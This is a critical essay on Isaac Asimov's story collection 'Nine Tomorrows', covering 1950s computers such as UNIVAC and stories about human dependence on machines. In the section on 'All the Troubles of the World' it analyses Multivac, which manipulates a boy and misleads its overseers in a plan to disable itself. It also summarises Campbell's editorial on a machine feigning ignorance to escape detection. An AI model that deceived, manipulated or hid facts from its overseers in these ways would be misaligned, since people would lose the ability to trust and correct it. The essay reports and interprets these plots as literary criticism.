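# Isaac Asimov's "Nine Tomorrows" and Its Stories of Computers and Human Dependence

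## The book, its nine stories and the computers of the 1950s

*Nine Tomorrows* is a collection of nine science fiction stories and two comic poems by the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992). Doubleday published it in 1959 as a hardback of 236 pages, and a British edition followed in 1963. In four of the stories, people have left some of their thinking to machines. The machines do all the arithmetic in "The Feeling of Power", put the knowledge of a whole trade into people's heads in "Profession", and help to govern the world in "All the Troubles of the World". In "The Last Question", they take over the search for a way to keep the universe from running down.

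Asimov trained as a chemist, earned a doctorate from Columbia University and taught biochemistry at Boston University's medical school while writing fiction for magazines. In *The Best of Isaac Asimov* (1973), he recalled that he gave up academic life in 1958 to write full time, and then wrote nearly everything except science fiction. The book therefore comes from the end of what he called his "gold decade".

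### What the book contains

Magazines had already printed every piece except the closing poem. In the book's order, the contents and their first appearances are:

| Piece | First appearance |
|---|---|
| "I Just Make Them Up, See!" (poem) | The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction, February 1958 |
| "Profession" | Astounding Science Fiction, July 1957 |
| "The Feeling of Power" | If, February 1958 |
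| "The Dying Night" | The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction, July 1956 |
| "I'm in Marsport Without Hilda" | Venture Science Fiction, November 1957 |
| "The Gentle Vultures" | Super-Science Fiction, December 1957 |
| "All the Troubles of the World" | Super-Science Fiction, April 1958 |
| "Spell My Name with an S" | Star Science Fiction, January 1958 |
| "The Last Question" | Science Fiction Quarterly, November 1956 |
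| "The Ugly Little Boy" | Galaxy, September 1958 |
| "Rejection Slips" (poem) | new in the book |

The four computer stories came out in four different magazines within a year and a half. "The Last Question" is the oldest, though it comes after the other three in the book. All nine stories deal with possible futures, as Fantasy Literature's review of the book says, but the subtitle, *Tales of the Near Future*, fits only loosely because "The Last Question" covers some ten trillion years.

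The other five stories vary in subject. In "The Dying Night", a stay-at-home scholar named Wendell Urth solves a murder mystery among astronomers. In "I'm in Marsport Without Hilda", an agent whose wife is away has to work out which of three drugged travelers is a smuggler. In "The Gentle Vultures", peaceable aliens wait near Earth for a nuclear war so that they can profit from helping the survivors, and cannot understand why the war does not come. "The Ugly Little Boy" follows a nurse, Edith Fellowes, who grows attached to a Neanderthal child whom a company has brought from the past. In "Spell My Name with an S", a physicist changes one letter of his surname on a numerologist's advice, and the change prevents a war.

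Dependence on computers recurs in the book but is not the subject of every story. The catalogue description of Asimov's *Nine Tomorrows* (1959) mentions a computer in two of its eight phrases, and also mentions "space-age detectives", "baffled aliens" and "a cave boy".

"Spell My Name with an S" is a borderline case because it involves a computer. In the opening scene, Asimov (1958) has the supposed numerologist tell his client, Marshall Zebatinsky, that he is really a mathematician who builds computers and studies probable futures. He argues that with enough data and a fast enough machine, the future can be predicted as probabilities, much as an air-defense crew must predict where a missile will be in order to hit it. He will compute Zebatinsky's future from the facts of his life, then repeat the computation with different names until one gives better odds of recognition. He changes only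 the name because his machine is "still crude", and a larger change would introduce more new variables than he could interpret. He charges fifty dollars and needs five weeks to produce an answer.

Zebatinsky takes the advice and becomes Sebatinsky. The odd switch of letters leads American officials to a distant relative of his who does secret nuclear research for the Soviet Union. The United States starts a matching program, the balance of terror holds, and Sebatinsky gets the university post he wanted. The numerologist turns out to be an alien who arranged this to win a bet. His computer never appears, and the blog post *From Asimov to Zebatinsky* (2021) points out that he may have only claimed to own one. The computer explains how the trick works, but no one in the story relies on computers, and the client does not believe in this one. Like "All the Troubles of the World", the story assumes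 that a machine with enough data about people can calculate what they will probably do.

### What a computer was to a reader of 1957

Someone who bought a science fiction magazine in 1957 had very probably never been in the same room as a computer. A computer then filled a room, was very expensive and needed specialists to prepare its data and run its programs. The best known was UNIVAC, the Universal Automatic Computer. Its designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, proposed a statistical machine to the US Census Bureau in 1946, and the first UNIVAC passed the bureau's tests in 1951. According to the Computer History Museum's *UNIVAC*, customers had installed 46 of these million-dollar systems within six years. Each contained about 6,100 vacuum tubes (glass valves that switched electric currents), weighed about eight tons and stored its working data as pulses in tanks of mercury. It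 could do 465 multiplications a second, according to IEEE-USA InSight, a magazine for American engineers.

Most Americans knew of UNIVAC from television. On November 4, 1952, CBS used one to forecast the presidential election between Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson. In the usual telling, the machine predicted a landslide for Eisenhower at 8:30 p.m., nobody believed it, and hours later CBS had to admit that the machine had been right.

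IEEE-USA InSight gives a messier timeline. At 8:30 CBS only showed viewers what a UNIVAC was, because barely a million votes had come in. Ira Chinoy, a journalism scholar at the University of Maryland, estimates that the landslide forecast came closer to 9:15. The programmers held it back because the polls had suggested a close race. At 10:30 viewers heard a milder forecast of 28 states for Eisenhower and 20 for Stevenson. An hour later the machine forecast 24 states for each man, and at 11:45 it gave odds of 100 to 1 in Eisenhower's favor. He won by 442 electoral votes to 89.

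The program used simple statistics. It compared the votes from each city or county that had reported with what the statisticians expected there based on past elections, then applied the difference to the places that had not yet reported.

Accounts of UNIVAC's election forecast differ on the details. Bochannek (2012), in *Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?*, leaves open whether CBS or the manufacturer, Remington Rand, suppressed the first forecast. According to the Computer History Museum's *UNIVAC Predicts an Eisenhower Win!*, the polls favored Stevenson, whereas IEEE-USA InSight has Eisenhower slightly ahead, which fits better with its own account of a race that looked close. WRVO (2012), a public radio station, notes that the early returns pointed to a landslide even without a computer's forecast. Chinoy, quoted in the University of Maryland's *The Dawn of Election Night Computer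 Forecasting*, calls the popular version of the story "cartoon-like".

But people remembered the popular version, and Remington Rand encouraged it. After midnight its representative, Art Draper, went on the air and said of the machine, "It was right. We were wrong. Next year we'll believe it." Soon people were calling any computer a UNIVAC. The console that viewers saw in the New York studio was a dummy, with lights that blinked using switches made for Christmas trees. The real machine was in a factory in Philadelphia. The public came to picture a computer as a huge machine somewhere out of sight, which experts tended and which gave better answers than they could.

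Popular interest in computers went beyond watching them. The July 1957 issue of the magazine that first printed "Profession", *Astounding* (1957), carried an advertisement for GENIAC, an "electrical brain" that readers could build at home for $19.95, the price of 57 copies of the magazine at 35 cents each. The kit contained more than four hundred parts and a manual with 33 circuits, which could play tic-tac-toe, encipher messages, do sums and work through syllogisms. The headline was "Can you think faster than this Machine?" Most people could have, since a GENIAC had no memory and could not run a program, and its owner had to rewire the circuits for each problem. The advertisement is therefore poor evidence of what a household could own, though it is good evidence of what people wanted from computers.

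The editor, John W. Campbell, also took up the subject in the same issue. His editorial was about the British researcher W. Ross Ashby's proposal for an "intelligence amplifier", a machine that would do for the mind what an engine does for the muscles. Campbell worried that such a machine, if it really were intelligent, would hide the fact from people. "Profession" begins two pages later. Its hero wants to be a computer programmer, which his best friend thinks is a dull way to live, "feeding some fool mile-long machine". Although Asimov set the story thousands of years in the future, the computer in that remark is still a longer version of UNIVAC.

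### Multivac

Asimov had been writing about robots since 1939, but he began writing about computers only after engineers had built real ones and the public had heard of them, as he admitted in his 1986 collection *Robot Dreams*. His most famous fictional computer is Multivac, which appears in more than a dozen stories between 1955 and 1983.

Multivac first appeared in "Question", a two-page story in the March 1955 issue of *Computers and Automation*, an early computer magazine. Ptak (2011) found the story between an advertisement for UNIVAC and an article on computers and weather prediction. This first Multivac has a billion tubes, roughly 160,000 times as many as UNIVAC, and its corridors have nooks where a technician can sit with a cup of coffee.

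The name came from a mistake. Asimov explained in his autobiography, *In Memory Yet Green* (1979), that he had somehow taken "Univac" to mean "one vacuum tube". A much greater machine would have many tubes, hence Multivac. (He later supplied another derivation. A character in "The Last Question" dimly remembers that the "ac" in such names once stood for "analog computer". In UNIVAC it stood for "automatic computer", and the machine was digital.)

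The etymology was wrong, but it suited the engineering of the time. Designers got more power from vacuum tubes by using more of them, which took more space, electricity and maintenance. Asimov wrote in 1986 that he could picture a larger computer only by "imagining more and more vacuum tubes heaved into it". The trend was real, and *Computers*, a popular book from the early 1960s, describes ground-based machines that took up whole buildings. But it also mentions missile computers small enough to fit in the palm of a hand, and Asimov admitted that he grasped miniaturization only once it had started. Both large and small computers appear in *Nine Tomorrows*. In "The Last Question", Multivac is at first as large as a city, and its successors become smaller and smaller. The characters of "The Feeling of Power" carry computers in their pockets.

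Few could afford a computer so large that it cost a million dollars, and the early buyers of UNIVAC included the Census Bureau and the Atomic Energy Commission. Asimov had to extend this only a little to imagine one government-owned computer for a whole country or planet. His Multivac always belongs to the government, and it answers questions that people ask, at first through specialists at its consoles.

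Little else about Multivac stays the same from story to story. In "Franchise" (1955) the public believes it to be half a mile long and three stories high. In "All the Troubles of the World" it fills Washington, D.C. At the start of Asimov's *The Last Question* it has "miles and miles of face". "Franchise" takes the UNIVAC forecast to its logical end. Multivac questions a single typical citizen and calculates from the answers how the country would have voted, which makes the vote unnecessary. In other stories it directs the economy or analyzes jokes. Asimov never reconciled these versions, and it would be a mistake to combine them into one prediction about one machine. Multivac has the size and duties that each plot requires. Two of the four computer stories in *Nine Tomorrows*, "Profession" and "The Feeling of Power", have different machines.

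### Reception and Asimov's favorites

Floyd C. Gale reviewed the book in *Galaxy* in October 1959 and gave it a little over four stars out of five. Few other writers, he thought, kept up so high a standard so consistently. He picked out "Profession" and "The Ugly Little Boy" as especially good, which makes one story about machines and one about a nurse and a child. (*Galaxy* had itself published "The Ugly Little Boy" a year earlier, so Gale was praising his own magazine's choice.)

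Asimov ranked "The Ugly Little Boy" third among all his stories, behind "The Bicentennial Man", a robot story of 1976, and "The Last Question", which he put first. His reasons for that first choice, given in the 1973 introduction to *The Best of Isaac Asimov*, have little to do with computers. The idea had come to him all at once, and he had written the story quickly and hardly changed a word. He also enjoyed its odd effect on readers, who remembered the plot perfectly but forgot the title, and sometimes the author, and kept writing to ask him what the story was called. When a man telephoned long-distance with the same problem, Asimov named the story before the caller could describe it.

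In 1975 Asimov recorded ten of his favorites for an audiobook. TV Tropes' *Science Fiction Favorites* page lists five pieces from *Nine Tomorrows* among them: the opening poem, "The Feeling of Power", "The Last Question", "Spell My Name with an S" and "The Ugly Little Boy". The list does not include "Profession" or "All the Troubles of the World".

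## Lost arithmetic and taped learning: "The Feeling of Power" and "Profession"

"The Feeling of Power" is set in a distant future where Earth is fighting a long war against Deneb and people can no longer do sums without a machine. Jehan Shuman, a senior programmer, has discovered by accident that a technician named Myron Aub can, and has brought him to the "New Pentagon" to demonstrate. Aub tells a general and a congressman that nine times seven is sixty-three, and the congressman checks the answer on his pocket computer.

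### How people lost arithmetic and Aub recovered it

Congressman Brant and Earth's president discuss how the knowledge was lost. People once designed computers themselves, then left computers to design better ones (as in "The Last Question"), until no living person knew how one worked. The president doubts that anyone could know. People also forgot arithmetic, though Asimov does not say when. Shuman mentions the massive computers "of a thousand years ago", but his grasp of history is hazy, and he attributes railroads to cave men.

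People still understand some mathematics. The general recognizes a written seventeen and can talk of fleets five or ten times as large as the enemy's, but he can't multiply two numbers himself. Earth even has mathematicians, one of whom, Loesser, asks whether the new method can integrate a transcendental function, which is far harder than multiplying. Loesser also doubts that anyone ever grew grain in soil or made fire with flint, so people have lost other skills besides arithmetic.

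Aub's hobby is rebuilding ancient computers, the simple ones that people designed. By studying their workings he found that he could imitate them on paper. He multiplies 17 by 23 as schoolchildren do:

1. Seven times three is 21, so he writes down 21.
2. One times three is 3. He writes the 3 under the 2 of 21 and adds, which gives 51.
3. Seven times two is 14 and one times two is 2. Set out in the same way, they add up to 34.
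4. He writes the 34 under the 51, one place to the left, and adds. The answer is 391.

Brant asks why the 3 goes under the 2, and Aub, who knows only the procedure, cannot tell him. It goes there because the 1 in 17 stands for ten, so one times three is really 30. Likewise, the 2 in 23 stands for twenty, so the 34 is really 340, and 51 + 340 = 391.

Aub cannot explain the multiplication table either. He knows that seven times three is 21 because the computer always gives 21, and he has checked it many times. Brant objects that this does not mean it always will, and Aub concedes the point. People now know arithmetic only by watching machines. Aub took his rules from old computers and his table from new ones, and everyone who doubts his answers checks them on a computer.

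The general then tries him with 5,738 × 7,239. After several sheets of paper Aub arrives at 41,537,382, which is correct. Shuman later divides 27 by 13 to six places in five minutes and gets 2.076923, also correct. (In the copy of Asimov's story that accompanied a university science seminar in February 2025, two digits of that answer have changed places. Loesser checks it on his computer and is amazed all the same.)

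In "The Feeling of Power," people have stopped calculating for themselves but can still quickly learn how. Brant gets the hang of multiplying in a week, and Shuman learns division within a month.

### What the army wants with it

Brant persuades the president to set up a secret "Project Number". He borrows Shuman's theory that a computer performs a finite number of operations on a finite amount of data, and that a human mind can perform the same operations. The plan makes more sense as satire on military planning than as engineering. The theory is true but ignores speed. Loesser worries that a mind may not give the same answer twice, but no one asks how a pilot calculating by hand would keep up with a missile defense. Asimov also doesn't explain why a computer should account for most of the cost of a warship when a congressman carries one in his pocket.

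The general in charge says a ship without a computer would take a fifth of the time to build and cost a tenth as much, so Earth could have fleets five or ten times the size of Deneb's. His dream is a manned missile. A missile has room for only a limited computer, few missiles get through, and the missile war is nearing a stalemate. One or two men on board, steering by graphitics (the project's name for arithmetic on paper), would make the weapon lighter and more intelligent. He also tells the scientists that "a man is much more dispensable than a computer." The proposal would have reminded readers in 1958 of Japan's suicide pilots.

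Aub leaves before the speech is over. He explains in a note that graphitics was only an amusement to him, that he had later hoped it might be useful in something like transport, and that he cannot face the responsibility for inventing it. Then he kills himself. Shuman stands unmoved at the grave and thinks that nine times seven is sixty-three. He doesn't need a machine to tell him so, because "The computer is in my own head." This thought gives him the feeling of power in the title.

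Readers usually take the story as a warning against neglecting arithmetic. The introduction to the seminar copy raises the question of what will happen if people forget how to do simple sums. The blog Right on the Left Coast (2009) connected the story with weak math skills at the time, and a commenter there recalled teaching it in algebra classes right after banning calculators. A copy on a University of Texas website has the heading "Isaac Asimov on liberation from the machine". But in the story, Brant uses that phrase while asking the president to back a weapons project, and he adds that it will help the party in power.

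The usual reading fits the first scene, where Asimov plainly enjoys showing powerful men who cannot multiply nine by seven, but it fits the ending badly. While both sides relied on computers, the war had settled into a stalemate, and a computer was too valuable to throw away. Once people can calculate again, their commanders can sacrifice them instead. After the general's speech, the story is much more persuasive about how an army would use people who can calculate than about the benefits of learning multiplication tables. It also contains very little mental arithmetic, since Aub and Shuman do nearly all their work on paper.

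Asimov had already written a gentler story about lost skills, "Someday" (1956), which is not in *Nine Tomorrows*. According to SuperSummary's *Someday*, schools in the story teach computing and engineering but not letters or numbers, and two eleven-year-old boys decide to reinvent writing for a club. The boys are just as unfamiliar with multiplication tables, and one of them asks how a table can talk, according to Schlock Value (2019).

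### Reading Day, Education Day and the Olympics

In "Profession," published in *Astounding*, everyone can read without having had to learn. The story follows George Platen, born in the year 6492, through a system that takes the place of study.

At eight, George goes to the town hall for Reading Day. A doctor sticks wires to his forehead, studies the traces from his brain, and lowers a helmet over his head. George holds a switch that will supposedly stop the machine if it hurts, though he later hears that the switch was a dummy. When the helmet comes off, he can read his own name on a card. Soon he cannot remember what it was like not to read.

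Education Day comes at eighteen. A second analysis shows which trades suit a person's brain, and officials match the results to quotas, regardless of which trade the person wants. A tape then supplies the knowledge. The doctor, Antonelli, tells George that the pattern of the brain is fixed at birth and that no amount of thinking will change it.

Most people then spend a year "oiling the stiff knowledge" before they enter the Olympics, a contest held every May within each trade. Colonized planets sponsor the contests and recruit from them. There are fifteen hundred such planets, and they pay Earth for its technicians in materials it needs. They could buy the tapes instead, but the tapes for a new specialty cost as much as a thousand technicians. A buyer from Novia, one of the richest planets, complains, much as a buyer of American cars in the 1950s might have, that this year's metallurgists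 differ from last year's only in knowing one new instrument, and that next year there will be another.

George wants to be a computer programmer. On Education Day officials tell him instead that his mind cannot accept a tape of any kind, and they send him to a House for the Feeble-minded. A year and a half later he walks out and flies to San Francisco, where he finds his old friend Armand Trevelyan competing as a metallurgist. (Asimov's dates slip here. George has his nineteenth birthday in the House, but by the story's own calendar it should be his twentieth.)

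### Where the tapes fall short

Trevelyan and his rivals have to measure the composition of a metal bar to four decimal places with a Beeman spectrograph, an instrument for identifying the elements in a sample. The organizers have disabled every spectrograph. Trevelyan's tape covered an older make, the Hensler. He decides that his Beeman needs a new part, doesn't find one among the spares, and loses time wondering whether he has made a mistake. The winner finishes in four minutes and twelve seconds, and Trevelyan is one of the last to finish.

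Trevelyan had known for weeks that the contest would use Beemans. When George suggests that he could have read up on them, Trevelyan thinks George is making fun of him, because he can't imagine someone who had only read a book matching someone who *knows*. He blames his tapes for his loss, since four of the top five came from San Francisco, where the tapes are better. He has a point, as his second-rate education contributed to his loss as much as any inflexibility did. He also managed to work on a machine that no one had taught him to use.

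For one reviewer this is where the story breaks down. Classics of Science Fiction's *"Profession" by Isaac Asimov* accuses Asimov of stacking the deck, because real people would not give up on study merely because it was slow. That is a fair criticism of Trevelyan, who had his life's ambition at stake and weeks in which to open a manual. Asimov does supply a motive, though, which is embarrassment. When George once hinted at learning something bit by bit, Trevelyan hooted that he would be weaving his own shirts next. (Researchers have since asked people whether they would swap study for a pill, a question for later.)

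George calls the Novian buyer by video telephone and presents his own conclusion, that tapes are bad for people because they teach too much too painlessly. He argues that someone who learned from books would get into the habit of learning, could master the next spectrograph in days, and might think of things that no taped person would.

The Novian asks how long it would take to train a metallurgist this way. George can only say years, and they settle on five. The Novian then asks who would feed and house the man in the meantime, whether the Beeman would have changed by then, and whether the man would be as expert as a taped rival. George admits that he might not be. Finally, the Novian asks whether George has thought up anything new in his own studies. He has not, and the screen goes blank. George had a decent answer to the question about new models, but he never answers the serious objection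 that someone would have to support the man for five years before he could work.

He thinks of a better argument afterward. A man called Beeman presumably invented the Beeman spectrograph, and no tape could have taught him how, because the spectrograph did not yet exist. The same problem applies to the tapes. If technicians make them, someone must have made the tapes that trained those technicians, and so on back to people who worked something out for themselves.

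Kara.Reviews' *Review of Profession*, written by a teacher, treats the story's main question as who finds new knowledge if everyone's knowledge is programmed. She would allow taping for rote skills but not for judgment. She thinks a tape might teach someone to fly a plane, but only years of experience and mistakes would teach them to make quick decisions. Asimov partly allows for this with the story's year of practice.

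George's reasoning is sound, but it proves only that somebody must work without a tape, not that such people are rare or that someone with a taped trade could never become one. A few months later, Asimov avoided the same regress in another way in "The Feeling of Power", where computers design the computers and no inventor is needed until Aub comes along.

### The House for the Feeble-minded

Back in the House after his escape, George learns from his roommate, Hali Omani, that it is really called an Institute of Higher Studies. The people who succeed there support the technology of all fifteen hundred planets by inventing the instruments and making the tapes.

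Omani explains how the Institute finds them. On Reading Day, doctors report about one child in ten thousand. By Education Day, nine in ten of these turn out to be false alarms, and nine in ten of those who then enter a House also fall short. That leaves one person in a million. Among Earth's eight billion people, that would be eight thousand, close to the ten thousand Omani mentions.

No instrument can detect originality, so the staff make the final selection by telling intelligent young people that they are feeble-minded and waiting to see who refuses to believe it. Those who accept it eventually get a tape and become social scientists. Among them are Omani, a psychologist, and Ladislas Ingenescu, a historian who acted on the Institute's behalf when he rescued George from a policeman in San Francisco and arranged his call to the Novian.

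Officials had told George that minds like his could not take a tape. Most people in the Houses later take one without any reported trouble, so for them the diagnosis was false. Asimov passes over this quickly, but it changes the story. George himself had learned to read by tape without harm.

### Is originality inborn?

George and Omani hold different theories of originality. George tells the Novian that original thinkers would come from the habit of learning, which suggests that a planet could raise any number of them. Omani treats originality as a rare capacity that the Institute can find but not produce. In the last pages George accepts Omani's view. He decides that his plan to teach a batch of untaped youngsters on Novia was only a plan for another House, although he had said nothing to the Novian about selecting one in a million.

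The plot cannot settle whether tapes stifle originality, because nobody on Earth has raised ordinary children on books to see what happens. Asimov also never shows a tape spoiling an original mind. He assumes that originality is rare and more or less inborn. He does show a different sort of damage in Trevelyan, whom easy learning has put off every other kind of learning. A different upbringing might have prevented that.

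In *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980), the critic Patricia S. Warrick compared the taped majority to robots. On her reading, Asimov sees most people as rigid and machine-like and the creative mind as a rare exception. Much in the story supports her. The Novian buyer discusses metallurgists by model year. Omani's main concern for everyone outside the Houses is that they not feel like failures. George shouts that the whole world is feeble-minded except him, and the ending comes uncomfortably close to confirming it.

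Ingenescu gives the best reply when he tells George that "people aren't machines". Machines of one type are so alike that a technician can know everything about them, he says, but people differ so much that a social scientist never finishes learning. He is trying to win George over, but his own career supports the claim, since he has had a tape and still has to study each new person he meets. He and his colleagues also spent time with books before they got their tapes, which is roughly the mixture George recommended to the Novian, and it seems to have done them good. Warrick is right about how this society treats people, but the taped characters are more capable than her comparison allows.

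### Choosing people by their defiance

Omani admits that the Institute's method can be cruel, "but it works". It is hard to see how he could know this, since the Institute tapes the people who fail and no one ever finds out what they might have invented. A first refusal does not tell the staff much, because by Omani's account everyone who arrives insists there has been a mistake. The staff are looking for persistence, and George has mixed motives for persisting. He wants status, a life on Novia, and revenge on Antonelli.

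Aub would have failed this test. He is timid with his superiors, he failed every examination meant to find gifted people, and he regards his discovery as a hobby. He would probably have settled happily into a House with a library and almost no duties, and the staff would have made him a social scientist. Asimov published the two stories seven months apart, and the selectors in "Profession" would miss an inventor like the one in "The Feeling of Power."

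The first selection is even harder to defend. It rejects 9,999 out of 10,000 children at the age of eight, using what Omani calls rule-of-thumb methods. If no machine can detect originality, this may lose far more talent than the Houses ever find.

The staff had better evidence about George than his temper. Before anyone called him feeble-minded, he had bought a book for registered programmers, failed to understand it, and bought others on mathematics and electronics until he could follow some of it. He studied in secret and lost sleep to do it. As a boy, he had also asked his father why the Olympics had that name and been told not to ask silly questions. George asks the same question in the last line of the story.

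## Computers that govern and outlast people: "All the Troubles of the World" and "The Last Question"

In "Profession" and "The Feeling of Power", people rely on machines but still govern themselves. In "All the Troubles of the World", they have handed over much of the work of governing to Multivac, a computer that has spread over fifty years from Washington, D.C., into every city and town. Multivac directs the world's economy and helps scientists, but its most important job is to hold all the known facts about every person on Earth.

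### What Multivac holds and what the officials gain

At eighteen, people start to supply those facts themselves. Hundreds of them gather in a Baltimore stadium after days of physical and neurological examinations, and an official named Randolph Hoch tells them to write down their innermost thoughts and most secret deeds. They will update the record every year. Hoch warns them not to lie, because the answers form a pattern and Multivac will detect any that do not fit. Anyone younger is included in a parent's file.

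Every day Multivac takes the facts about four billion people and projects them one day ahead. The Central Board of Corrections then receives a list of likely crimes, with a probability for each, on a stack of paper six inches thick that no human could read. Its officers watch or talk to the people concerned. One character remembers from her childhood how the authorities telephoned a man at a bank and told him to leave fifty thousand dollars alone when he had only been thinking about taking it.

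In "All the Troubles of the World," murder has nearly disappeared, but wife-beating, which Multivac has predicted for only five years, has not. One morning's list contains at least two thousand likely cases, and the Board's chairman expects perhaps 30 percent of them, or about six hundred, to happen anyway.

The chairman, Bernard Gulliman, is a politician with a one-year term. There were eight murders during his predecessor's term. Gulliman means to be the first chairman with none, and he looks forward to the publicity. When the number of predicted crimes drops by 8 percent in his first weeks, he knows that he didn't cause the drop but that voters won't realize this. He therefore has a political incentive to give Multivac more work, and he next wants it to predict who will get diabetes, tuberculosis or cancer.

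Harold Quimby, who runs the complaints department at the Baltimore station, thinks that peace and prosperity were too abstract to make up for the loss of privacy, and that people needed a personal reward. Anyone may therefore walk in, type a question and get the best available answer within minutes. Multivac adds each question to the asker's file, which further reduces their privacy.

Nobody in the story asks how often Multivac's forecasts are right. The public assumes they are, and a boy whose father is under house arrest says that "Multivac doesn't make mistakes." The forecasts' accuracy would be hard to check, because a crime that officers prevented looks the same as one that no one was going to commit. The Institute in "Profession" has the same problem with the people it rejects.

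### How an arrest makes the crime more likely

The father is Joseph Manners, a mild man who has no idea what he is supposed to be planning. Multivac has named him in connection with a crime worse than murder, its own destruction. Ali Othman, the civil servant who coordinates its work, keeps this off the list that Gulliman sees, for fear that the chairman will interfere. Until he realizes his mistake, each step Othman takes to prevent the crime makes it more likely:

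1. Multivac gives the crime a probability of 12.3 percent. Othman puts Manners under observation, and the figure rises.
2. Officers confine Manners to his house. The figure reaches 17.3 percent.
3. They arrest him, although he protests that the law forbids arresting a man for a crime he has only planned. The figure reaches 22.4 percent.
4. His sixteen-year-old son, Ben, goes to ask Multivac how to help him. An officer lets the boy leave the house because the orders mention only the father.
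5. Othman remembers that a sixteen-year-old has no file of his own, so the forecast may concern the son. He orders a search, and the figure falls to 19.6 percent.
6. Multivac gives Ben a card with directions to its own interior in Washington, where he is to push down a small lever when a red light shows. Officers find the record of that answer and send men after him. The figure drops below 4 percent, and two men catch Ben before he gets to the lever.

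Ben means no harm. He would have had no question to ask if no one had suspected his father, so the forecast creates the danger it predicts. Othman works out that Multivac planned all of this. It chose the Manners family because Ben looks exactly like a page who works for a Dr. Trumbull inside the computer, and a man there mistakes him for the page and calls him "Jim".

Asimov plants another clue that Othman never mentions. Multivac also picked Ben from all the applicants for a ticket to the stadium, where he heard Hoch say that people could take their personal problems to Multivac.

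### Honesty, exhaustion and the sibyl

The plan fails because Multivac's instructions require it to report the changing probability, which rises when the officials take a wrong step and falls when they take a right one. Multivac must also file every answer it gives, including those it gave Ben. Othman fears that with practice it will learn to hide some facts and leave others unrecorded. Nobody could then tell whether an instruction was another suicide attempt, and he expects Multivac to succeed eventually.

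He could have put the case more strongly. Multivac has already let the officials think that it meant the father, and its card told Ben to pose as a special courier. It just cannot falsify its own reports. The people in charge of it can falsify theirs, and when Gulliman demands to know why no one told him of the danger, Othman evades the question with a half-truth.

John W. Campbell had published a related idea nine months earlier, in his editorial on intelligence amplifiers in the July 1957 Astounding. He imagined that such a machine, asked to solve India's social and economic problems, might recommend a scheme of breeding between castes, which he defended with an analogy to cattle. But a machine that knew all of human history would also foresee that people would smash it for saying so, and the intelligent reply would be "Gee, Boss . . . that's too tough for me." An operator less intelligent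 than the machine could never detect the pretense. Campbell's machine feigns ignorance to survive, whereas Othman expects Multivac to hide things because it wants to die. The editorial is evidence that the idea of a deceptive computer was around in 1957, but Asimov did not necessarily get it there.

Gulliman cannot understand why a computer would want to destroy itself. Othman suggests that Multivac has become so complex that it reacts like a living thing, and that it is tired after fifty years of people loading their troubles onto it. To test this, he types in a question no one has asked before: what does Multivac itself want more than anything else? A small card comes out with the answer, "I want to die." The card gives no reason, so the tiredness remains Othman's guess.

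Asimov took this ending from an ancient tale. He wrote in a later collection that he had made a touching story about an old sibyl, or prophetess, longer, more intricate and more modern, but had kept its last line. He very probably meant the sibyl of Cumae. In the *Satyricon*, a Roman novel by Petronius, a boastful host claims to have seen her hanging in a jar. When boys asked her what she wanted, she said she wanted to die. In Ovid's version of the myth, Apollo had granted her a thousand years of life but not lasting youth. Multivac is about fifty and suffers from overwork rather than a long life.

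The lever in Multivac's suicide plan would have burned out only enough circuits to need a month of repairs. Gulliman believes that even a short stoppage would have brought down the government and wrecked the economy, so people would have suffered far more than the machine. Yet when he learns that Multivac tried to destroy itself, he asks only why and whether someone can fix it. He dismisses Othman's explanation as madness, and neither man suggests giving Multivac less to do.

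### Seven settings for one question

No one asks the computer what it wants in "The Last Question". For ten trillion years, people ask it how to keep the stars burning. The story begins on May 21, 2061, a week after Multivac has found a way to run the whole Earth on solar power. Two technicians, Adell and Lupov, are drinking together and arguing about whether the new supply will last forever. Lupov points out that every star runs down eventually. He bets five dollars that nobody can ever reverse this, and Adell puts the question to Multivac. In later ages other people put it to Multivac's successors, as Asimov describes:

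| Setting | Who asks | Machine and its size | What people understand of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, 2061 | Adell, on a bet with Lupov | Multivac, miles long and partly underground | A "vague notion" of its general plan |
| A family's spaceship | Jerrodd, to calm his daughters | Microvac, a metal rod as long as the ship | Almost nothing except what it does |
| The Galaxy, 20,000 years later | MQ-17J, an immortal official | Galactic AC, a thousand feet across, with pocket contacts two inches wide | Roughly what it consists of; MQ-17J has never seen it |
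| Space between galaxies | Zee Prime, a mind that has left its body behind | Universal AC, a two-foot globe, with the rest in hyperspace | No one can picture the rest or has any part in building it |
| A dying universe | Man, whose minds have nearly merged | Cosmic AC, none of it in ordinary space | Its size and nature no longer mean anything to Man |
| After ten trillion years | Man's last mind | AC, in hyperspace | Asimov does not say |
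| After space and time | Nobody | AC | Nobody is left |

In "The Last Question," people understand the computer very little at first and eventually not at all. Even in 2061 Multivac has to adjust and correct itself, because no human could do it quickly or well enough, and its attendants look after it only superficially. By Zee Prime's time, each Universal AC spends a million years or more gathering what it needs to design its successor. The people of "The Feeling of Power" have also let computers design computers, but Aub can still take an old one apart and learn from it.

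Asking the computer a question becomes easier as "The Last Question" goes on. Adell has to translate his question into symbols, Jerrodd asks aloud and gets a printed strip, MQ-17J hears a voice, and Zee Prime thinks his question and receives a thought in return. Cooperman, in *Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer*, traces this change and connects it with the loss of people's physical existence. The growing ease also helps explain why nobody minds knowing so little about the computer. Jerrodd knows almost nothing about his Microvac, yet he feels lucky to own one.

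### Entropy and a sum that goes wrong

Entropy is a measure of disorder, and in a closed system it does not decrease. A hot star in cold space can do work because heat flows from one to the other. Once everything has reached the same temperature, the energy still exists but no one can use it. A tree lowers entropy locally when it builds itself out of air and water, but it needs sunlight to do this, and entropy rises by more elsewhere. The universe as a whole has no outside source of energy.

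The characters' remedies therefore only delay the end. Zee Prime gathers hydrogen to make a small star of his own. Man considers crashing white dwarfs (the burnt-out cores of stars) together, but that would produce only one new star for every thousand destroyed.

In the third setting, MQ-17J worries about a more immediate problem, overpopulation. The Galactic AC has abolished death from old age, the population now doubles every ten years, and the Galaxy is almost full. He calculates that people will fill a thousand galaxies in a hundred years, a million in a thousand years, and the known universe in ten thousand.

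Only the first figure is right. A hundred years contain ten doublings, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Filling a million galaxies takes twenty doublings, or 200 years, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Filling the story's universe of a hundred billion galaxies takes about 36.5 doublings, so people would run out of room in about 370 years. His companion, VJ-23X, is already 223, and both men could expect to see that happen.

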